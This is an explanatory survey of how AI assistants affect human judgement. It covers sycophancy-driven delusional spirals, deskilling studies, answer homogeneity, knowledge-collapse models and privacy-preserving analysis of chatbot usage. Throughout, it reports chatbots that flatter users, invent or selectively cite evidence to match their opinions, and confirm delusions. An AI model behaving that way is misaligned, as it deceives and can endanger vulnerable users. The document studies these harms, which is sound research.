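A few users have come out of long conversations with chatbots convinced that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that has documented almost 300 such cases. The paper links serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and uses a mathematical model to test whether flattery could cause such delusions in someone who reasons well.

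Their model also works for the water example. The water is unsafe, but the user begins undecided. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, more often the one she currently leans towards. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each pointing the right way with probability 3/5. In an impartial reply it mentions one at random, while in a sycophantic reply it mentions, or invents, whatever evidence best supports what she just said. She updates her belief correctly, except that she assumes every reply is impartial. Each piece of evidence changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so if she hears 12 more pieces for the wrong view than against it, she is 99% sure that the water is safe, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

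Such spirals were very rare in the simulations when the chatbot was impartial, but happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, because its inventions did not depend on the user's opinion.

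Preventing the chatbot from inventing anything helped but did not solve the problem. If the user says the water is unsafe, a chatbot that always flatters but never lies can find true evidence for this 84% of the time. If she says it is safe, she hears evidence of danger only when both pieces of evidence point that way, which happens 36% of the time. While she is undecided, she hears evidence of danger 60% of the time on average, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once she is more than about 71% sure the water is safe, over half of the true evidence she hears supports her mistake.

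A user who was warned that the chatbot might be flattering her, and who estimated how often from its replies, was also much less likely to spiral. The risk was greatest with moderately sycophantic chatbots, since constant flattery is easy to notice. Even with both safeguards, spirals were more common with a chatbot that was sycophantic in at least a fifth of its replies than with an impartial one.

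These are simulations without human participants. Chandra and colleagues consider an ideal reasoner the most resistant user one could expect. This seems doubtful, because a stubborn person who barely listens to chatbots would be safer than the simulated user, as would anyone who also consults a human expert.

Evidence from real conversations is suggestive. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, and that chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. The study also counts summaries of what the user had said as sycophantic (36.3% of messages), although good listeners summarise too. The logs come from people who spiralled into delusion, so they cannot show how many others received similar praise and came to no harm.

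### Tests and the 2026 Model Spec

Most tests for sycophancy ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint of what the user believes. Sharma and colleagues use hints such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and also challenge correct answers in follow-ups. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, SycEval, that found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading models. Rates in ordinary use vary by subject. An Anthropic study quoted by the blogger Simon Willison found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

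A test in which the user is always wrong is flawed because a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. Measuring justified deference requires some users who are right and some who offer real evidence. Tests of social sycophancy have no answer key, so Cheng and colleagues had to rely on the judgement of Reddit users.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has discouraged sycophancy since before the GPT-4o update. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops most of the detailed guidance on style but still tells the model to approach questions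 objectively by default. Users can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model should not give one merely because they seem likely to welcome it.

The Spec also tries to prevent the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what a person really wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns equally against this and against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval." If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz finds the new version of the Spec similar to the old one in practice, and contrasts its rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

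### From one user to a society

The argument that sycophancy harms a whole society goes roughly like this. Assistants tell users they are right more often than other people would, which makes users surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Many users also ask an assistant instead of a person who might have disagreed. Millions of users therefore correct fewer mistakes and settle fewer quarrels.

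There is good evidence for the first step, although the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. The second rests on experiments that measured people's intentions just after a conversation, not whether they went on to apologise. For the third, Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of with people. The survey result does not show whom they would otherwise have talked to, and a friend might have flattered them too.

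Nobody has yet shown that sycophancy's effects on individuals add up to society-wide harm, but even small effects plausibly could. Suppose a quarrel ends if either side apologises, and each side independently apologises half the time. Then 75% of quarrels end. If both sides consult a sycophantic assistant and each becomes a tenth less likely to apologise, only about 70% end. In every million quarrels, 52,500 more would go unresolved, though no one could tell which ones the assistants had prolonged.

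The effect on shared beliefs is less predictable, because flattery pushes people in different directions. In the original town, where residents copied one another, an assistant that convinced each of them to trust their own clue would prevent the cascade. A third of residents would drink the bad water, compared with a fifth on average under the cascade, but a vote among 101 of them would almost always get the right answer. But if most residents start with the same misconception, many of them need to change their minds, and the assistant would tell each of them that there was no need.

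## Dependence on AI, lost skills and uniform thinking

Someone who accepts an AI assistant's answer without checking it depends on the assistant for that belief. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, and it is often sensible. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could have looked into any one of them, but not all. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted experts.

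Hardwig argues that a patient can reasonably believe a diagnosis if she has good reason to think that her doctor has good reasons for it, even if she doesn't understand them. She can ask other doctors whether hers is competent, but then she is relying on them instead. The chain can be long, provided it ends with somebody who has the evidence. Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was calculated.

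He allows some exceptions. A patient may refuse to defer to a doctor who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the patient may have to suspend judgement.

### When dependence does harm

Hardwig's argument suggests that dependence becomes harmful when the source is often wrong, its errors go unnoticed, people lose the ability to check it, or everyone relies on the same source. Calculators, doctors and chatbots meet these conditions to different degrees.

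| | Calculator | Doctor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it often wrong? | Almost never | Sometimes | Rarely on easy questions, more often on hard ones |
| Do errors go unnoticed? | A rough estimate catches most typing slips | Patients miss them, but colleagues may not | Often, since wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones |
| Do people lose the ability to check? | Many forget long division, at little cost | Patients never had it, and other doctors keep it | Possibly, including people whose job is to check |
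| Does everyone use the same one? | In effect, yes | No | Hundreds of millions of people share a few |

The conditions matter mostly in combination. Nearly everyone relies on calculators for the same arithmetic, and many people could no longer do it by hand, but this does little harm because the answers are right. Relying on a doctor can be safe even when patients can't check the advice themselves, provided that somebody can. A chatbot could be worse than either if the people who would have caught its mistakes lose the ability to do so.

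As earlier sections described, even leading models still get some hard questions wrong, and people are poor at noticing false claims. A more recent question is how relying on AI affects people's own skills.

### Three studies of skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost reports that the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, some used a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and some practised without AI. All the pupils then worked without AI.

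With the ordinary chatbot, pupils' grades on the practice problems were 48% higher than those of pupils without AI, but their grades afterwards were 17% lower. The protective version raised practice grades by 127% and avoided most of the later harm. Practice grades were therefore no guide to what pupils had learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

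*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with programmers, done for Anthropic. The 52 programmers each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library they had never used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. (The paper calls this a 17% difference, but it is about 15% of the available marks.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the other group had run into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer would need most.

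Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65% and took only two or three minutes longer. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the seven may have been more eager to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

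The researchers had trouble finding a comparison group that didn't use AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

Both trials studied people learning something new. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the technology was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 105.

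The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. For instance, patients aged 60 or over had more than three times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a modest change in the mix of patients could change the overall rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds after exposure to AI, but they could not adjust for everything. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A later study by Okumura and colleagues found evidence in the other direction, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal".

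Even if the decline is real, it harms patients only when the AI is unavailable or misses something the doctor would once have seen. The decline would justify having doctors practise without the AI, but not switching off a system that finds more adenomas overall.

Other studies deserve less weight. A 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites it as showing that ChatGPT made people worse at remembering their own arguments and changed the connections in their brains. But the study was small and does not establish lasting damage, since lower brain activity during a task may mean only that the person was doing less of it. Shen and Tamkin point out that surveys in which frequent AI users report or display weaker critical thinking cannot show whether the AI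 use or the weaker thinking came first.

### Help that improves learning

AI has also helped people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The title slightly overstates the result, because finding no significant difference between the two kinds of hint does not show that they were equivalent.

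*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system commented on their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large effect.

In both cases the learner did the work. The AI gave a hint or a comment, whereas the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish school would give the answer. Whether the learner does the work seems to matter more than which model they use. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4 in both versions of their tutor and changed only the instructions around it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of many studies, found no reliable difference between platforms or between versions of ChatGPT.

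People can make the same choice without a special tutor, but not everyone does. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the rosters of elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so their competitors have a strong reason to use it in ways that leave them able to work without it. Pupils whose homework counts towards their final grade have the opposite incentive.

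### Similar answers from different models

If people rely on AI for ideas as well as facts, they may start to think alike. Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that help from AI made individual stories more creative but made the stories as a group more similar. Writers could not have noticed this loss of variety by looking only at their own stories.

Switching to a different company's model may not make the answers much more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of the answers with software that gives unrelated texts about 0.1 and identical ones 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When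 asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models repeatedly used "time is a river". The second most common metaphor, "time is a weaver", appeared far less often.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated texts are the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. For example, a sentence comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief are both about time. They found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically had a similarity score of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

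Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 80.5% of the answers from 15 models compared time to a river, but people have also made that comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Doshi and Hauser's result is more useful here because they compared people who had AI help with people who did not.

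A simple instruction can reduce some of the sameness. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase. Few users would think to add such an instruction, though the company running the assistant could add it for them.

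Uniform answers can spread shared errors, and they also do harm when a question has many good answers and people hear only one. The sameness can be hard to detect. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them without its help. A reader, or another AI system searching the web, would mistake the article for an independent opinion. Journalists caused a similar problem before when they all read the same top search results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

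### A model of knowledge collapse

Peterson defined "knowledge collapse" as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. Acemoglu and colleagues borrow the term for something more drastic, the disappearance of a society's general knowledge, and give a mathematical model of how that could happen.

Suppose a resident wants to know what to do about lead in her water. She needs general knowledge, such as which kinds of pipe leach lead, and knowledge of her own case, such as which pipes her house has. If she investigates, she learns about her own house and also a little general knowledge, which she shares with the town. She investigates for her own house's sake, because what one person adds to the town's general knowledge is too small to affect her.

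The only thing people choose in the model is how much effort to put into learning. In its simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both the general facts and her own case:

Expected payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

X is how precise the town's general knowledge is, and Y is how precise her knowledge of her own case is. G converts precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth. Her own effort and advice from an AI system both raise Y. Better advice therefore leaves less for her effort to add, so she sensibly makes less effort. But her neighbours do the same, so fewer discoveries reach the town's general knowledge, which also goes out of date as the world changes. When X falls, knowing about her own pipes is less useful, which discourages effort further.

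Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Once the stock of knowledge is very small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. The stock recovers if people's effort falls by less than that, and shrinks towards zero if it falls by more. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, meaning that effort changes by 4% for each 1% change in its reward. At an elasticity of 2, halving the stock only halves effort, so the stock recovers. At 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the stock disappears.

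An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means a 10% drop in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the elasticity. Below 4, the model has no trap of this kind, but more accurate AI advice still reduces general knowledge. Beyond some level of accuracy, it leaves people worse off than less accurate advice would.

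That last result depends mainly on the assumption that AI gives personal advice without adding to general knowledge. That assumption is already false in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. In a version where AI does make discoveries, Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. They also consider AI that helps people pool what they know, in which case their warning holds only if this benefit grows slowly enough as the advice improves.

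Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are all alike and that each generation acts once, without overlapping with the next. A real town has retired plumbers who will explain the pipes to anyone who asks, and a few people who would study plumbing for pleasure. Both groups would keep some knowledge alive even if the practical reward for learning fell.

Some evidence supports the first part of the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell as people took their questions to AI. Wikipedia shows a similar pattern on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These studies show people contributing less to a shared stock of knowledge, but not that programmers as a whole know less, since the site may have already answered many of the questions people stopped posting.

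One remedy in the model is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate, so that people keep learning. *Cognitive Commons* considers this infeasible in most cases, and companies seem unlikely to advertise it. The other remedy is to get better at sharing what people discover, which always helps in the model. How the sharing works also matters. Using a related model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one worsens people's learning in at least one respect.

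Simulations by Collins and colleagues suggest a less drastic remedy than giving people worse advice. They studied Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than finding things out, but as more people copy, fewer notice that the world has changed, and the population ends up no better off. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), the paradox remained when people could also copy from an AI system. It disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could then learn for themselves. This remedy requires people to notice the failure and still know how to learn without the AI.

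## Measuring effects on society from private usage data

AI companies probably hold much of the evidence about how assistants affect public beliefs. If thousands of people in a town have told a chatbot that they no longer trust the tap water, the company has a record of it, along with records of their illnesses, affairs and money troubles. Outsiders should not read these conversations, and most users would presumably prefer that company staff didn't either. Several companies have therefore built software that looks for patterns across millions of conversations and reports only the patterns.

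### How Clio works

Anthropic's system is the best documented. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and extracts features such as its topic and language, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and gathers the closest ones into clusters.
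3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.
6. The system groups the clusters under broader headings for analysts to browse.

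A message from a woman on Mill Lane whose water tastes of metal might be summarized as "asks about a metallic taste in tap water". An analyst would see only a cluster with a title like "Advise on household water quality". Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49 in 2024.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It was 84% accurate on a second set about troubling subjects, including conspiracy theories. Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations that covered several subjects. Real conversations change subject more than artificial ones, so 94% is probably close to a best case. Sorting by topic also doesn't measure what users ended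 up believing.

For the privacy test, a language model checked a sample of 5,000 conversations for identifying information at each stage. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. The model had been right 98% of the time on examples with known answers, but the test could not reveal a leak that both this model and the one in step 5 missed.

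Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could get private details past all the layers of their own copy of Clio in up to 65% of the invented medical conversations they targeted. Anthropic's outside auditors had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues say the audit did not consider attackers with the kind of access that outside researchers now have. Kairouz works at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, and helped to develop an alternative to Clio with a formal guarantee.

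### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards rely on language models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much the published results can depend on any one record, such as a single conversation. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one conversation and any set of possible results:

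Probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

The δ is a small allowance for rare failures. If it is zero, the results can change an observer's odds that a particular conversation was in the data by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. For example, an observer who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the conversation was included could become at most 2.7% sure if ε is 1, but up to 60% sure if ε is 5.

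A company can achieve this by adding random noise to a count. With a standard kind of noise and an ε of 1, the published number would be within 3 of the true one about 97% of the time. The noise makes it hard to tell whether two or three conversations were about a rare illness, but barely affects a count of 1,000.

Written descriptions are much harder to protect. At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a differentially private system similar to Clio. It adds noise when it forms clusters and when it counts their members. Each sampled conversation can contribute up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts too. A model then writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords alone. Since that model is given no conversations, it can't reveal one even if it fails to follow its instructions.

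The cost is lost detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio their system also found. The ε values here add up the four parts of each setting:

| Total ε | Largest possible change in odds | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 times | 27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 8% |

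Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak privacy guarantee, and it loses most of the topics. These are worst-case limits, and a typical conversation would be much safer than they suggest. But the guarantee covers only one conversation at a time, so for a user with 50 conversations in the data, the limit on ε is 50 times as high.

A company could combine the two approaches by publishing differentially private counts of, say, conversations in which its assistant endorsed a conspiracy theory, while keeping the more detailed descriptions internal.

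### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined usage data with an experiment. The researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar themes, without any human reading the conversations. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

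A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users would have hidden most of what the researchers were studying. In an early sample, most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. People who want company may choose voice, so this difference alone doesn't show that talking aloud makes people more emotional.

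The experiment could address this because the researchers assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different instructions for using it. Over 28 days, voice was associated with better well-being among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, while longer use was associated with worse well-being. The result for longer use is weaker evidence of an effect, since participants could decide how long to talk and lonelier people may have talked more. The voice result has a related problem, because if voice leads people to talk for longer, comparing only people with equal usage removes part of its effect.

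Both the usage data and the experiment linked very heavy use to signs of emotional dependence. This differs from epistemic dependence, since someone can be fond of a chatbot and still check its claims. The study is relevant here mostly for its method, which combined usage data showing how common a pattern was among real users with an experiment that helped to show what might cause it.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

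Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring harm to people's judgement. They used Clio to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, which is about society as a whole. This study is about "situational disempowerment", in which a person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements not authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

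A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm, on a scale from none to severe:

| Potential harm | What it means | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user relies on the AI systematically for right and wrong |
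| Action distortion | The user leaves important personal decisions or actions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe categories, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. The distortion usually came from flattering agreement with what the user already thought, and rarely from outright invention. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% for software development.

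The rates sound small, but a popular chatbot has a lot of conversations. At 100 million a day, the volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, 0.076% would be:

0.00076 × 100 million × 7 days = 532,000 conversations a week

This estimate counts conversations, not people, and one person in a crisis might have dozens of such conversations. It also applies Claude's rate to a hypothetical chatbot, though other companies' models may flatter more or less.

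The classifier's errors matter more. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is good agreement, but on a four-level scale a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Rates for rare categories are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%, and removing them would bring the weekly figure below 200,000. On the other hand, an earlier screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

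Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users who have come to believe something false usually don't know it yet, so they have no reason to complain. Ratings were well below average only where users seemed to have acted against their values or made value judgements that were not their own, probably because the signs the researchers looked for in those cases often included regret.

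The severe cases are alarming but not typical of diffuse harm. On the study's scale, a case is "mild" if the assistant is sycophantic or lets a minor factual error pass, and the main results exclude mild cases. If an assistant made everyone slightly too suspicious of tap water, the severe rate might not change.

### Politics in ordinary conversations

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a newer analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Of the US conversations, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. That is around 25 conversations even if the whole sample was American, so the estimate is rough.

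The low figure fits the eight-week experiment with secret persuasion described earlier, in which political subjects rarely came up. But Anthropic found that users more often asked for information that could help them decide, such as where candidates stood on an issue. An assistant could influence those users by choosing which facts to include, without recommending a candidate.

### What usage data cannot show

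Studies like these can show how common something is within one product and whether it is becoming more common, but the reasons for a change are harder to find. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had increased, particularly from about June 2025. The rise began around the time Anthropic released new models, but the models may not have caused it.

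A change in what people talk about can raise the overall rate of worrying conversations. Suppose 8% of relationship conversations and 0.5% of all others are worrying. If relationship conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises from about 0.9% to 1.25%, even though the assistant behaves as before. Sharma and colleagues checked for this and found that rates had also risen within the riskiest subjects. They could not rule out that more vulnerable people had begun giving ratings, or that users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

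There is also no comparison group. If a chatbot agrees with a man that his neighbours are spying on him, the transcript does not show whether he would otherwise have found the same encouragement on a forum or whether a friend would have talked him out of it. It also seldom shows what he did next, because the researchers see each conversation in isolation and learn this only if he returns to the same one and mentions it.

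People outside the data may matter just as much, including those who hear a claim from a user and those who use other companies' assistants. If ten assistants share an error, no single company can tell from its own records how few independent opinions are left. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts so that other companies can run the same analysis, which would at least allow comparisons.

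### A staggered rollout with repeated surveys

A better study would compare similar places that get the same change to an assistant at different times. Suppose a company has an update that makes its assistant less flattering. It could release the update in a random half of 400 towns and in the rest six months later. Independent researchers would survey the same random sample of residents in every town before the first release and again just before the second. They might ask factual questions along with how sure people are of their answers, whom they trust, and whether they have changed their minds about anything lately. Then:

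Effect = change in early towns − change in late towns

If a national scandal about lead broke in the meantime, it would affect both groups and mostly cancel out. Researchers could detect effects that spread by word of mouth by choosing whole towns and surveying people who never use the assistant. With more than two release dates, they could also check whether an effect grew or faded, and every town would still get the update eventually.

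Such a study would have to be large. With 80,000 people, 200 from each town, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, or 0.35 points on the 100-point scale used earlier for trust in tap water. The 0.2-point slant in that example would probably still go undetected. The result is an average over all residents, so if only a fifth of them used the assistant and nobody else was affected, the effect on each user would have to be about 1.8 points to have the same chance of detection. These figures assume that each person's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 over time, that 1% of the variation in ratings lies between towns, and that this town-level part has a correlation of 0.9 over time.

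Companies update their models often, so holding one back for six months would also be difficult in practice. People have friends in other towns, which would make the two groups more alike. It would be wrong to give some towns a more flattering assistant just to see what happened, so researchers could study only changes that the company had good reason to make anyway.

Even so, besides its use in research, a staggered release can limit the harm from a bad update. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, would have reached fewer people if it had gone to a few regions first.

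Companies have shown some interest in following people over time. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) discusses how to assess AI's influence on a learner's progress over time, not just on a final exam. The same question applies to adults' judgement, which no exam measures.

### Who gets access

Most of the studies above had authors at the company that held the data. Companies therefore choose most of the questions, and they can decline to publish embarrassing results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders have had to rely on companies' own analyses or on public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use.

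In a pilot that spring, three outside groups designed their own studies for Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists the groups as coming from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic ran the data collection, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Outsiders could ask their own questions, but Anthropic had picked the groups, and they had to trust it to run the system properly.

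Embedded assessors, who work inside a company, could in principle check more. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This access does not necessarily extend to effects on the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, meant to test claims about their capabilities and safeguards. An assessor could do this well without examining what users believe.

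European law may let researchers obtain usage data without relying on companies to volunteer it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure, and the company can object if a request would expose confidential information. Enterprise DNA, a business website, reports that the EU has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. If so, researchers could request some of OpenAI's data. But the designation seems to concern ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear whether it would cover an ordinary conversation about a marriage or a conspiracy theory.

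### The surveillance objection

A system that can find the users who distrust the tap water can also find those who distrust the government. The company running it might misuse that ability, or a state might force it to. Removing names doesn't fully solve this problem, because a summary can expose a community without identifying any of its members. Users who know about the analysis may also stop confiding in the assistant, which would be bad for them and would distort the data.

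Tamkin and colleagues take these risks seriously. They reply that Clio collects summaries instead of full conversations where it can, that few people can see sensitive results, and that the original system did not support analysis by geography. They consulted civil liberties experts and published the method so people would know about it. They also argue that tests before release cannot anticipate every harm, so a company that never looked at how people used its models would miss some.

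There is a good argument for studying private usage data, but the safeguards vary with the purpose. Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations, which applies to research on broad patterns. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This has helped them find networks of spam accounts whose individual conversations looked innocent. The privacy of the research therefore depends on company policy as well as on the software. The policy can change, and by October 2026 Anthropic was publishing separate figures for the United States.

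This objection applies less to the staggered rollout. The company would need to know roughly where its users live, but nobody would have to analyse any conversations, because the evidence would come from people who had agreed to answer a survey.

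## Tools that help people check claims and deliberate

Most of the work described so far tries to detect or limit harm, but a smaller group of researchers wants to build AI that improves public reasoning. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for Forethought, a research group that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, divides this work into two parts. The first is making AI systems better at working out what is true, ideally faster than their more dangerous abilities improve. The second is social: getting people to trust AI systems' findings as much as those findings deserve.

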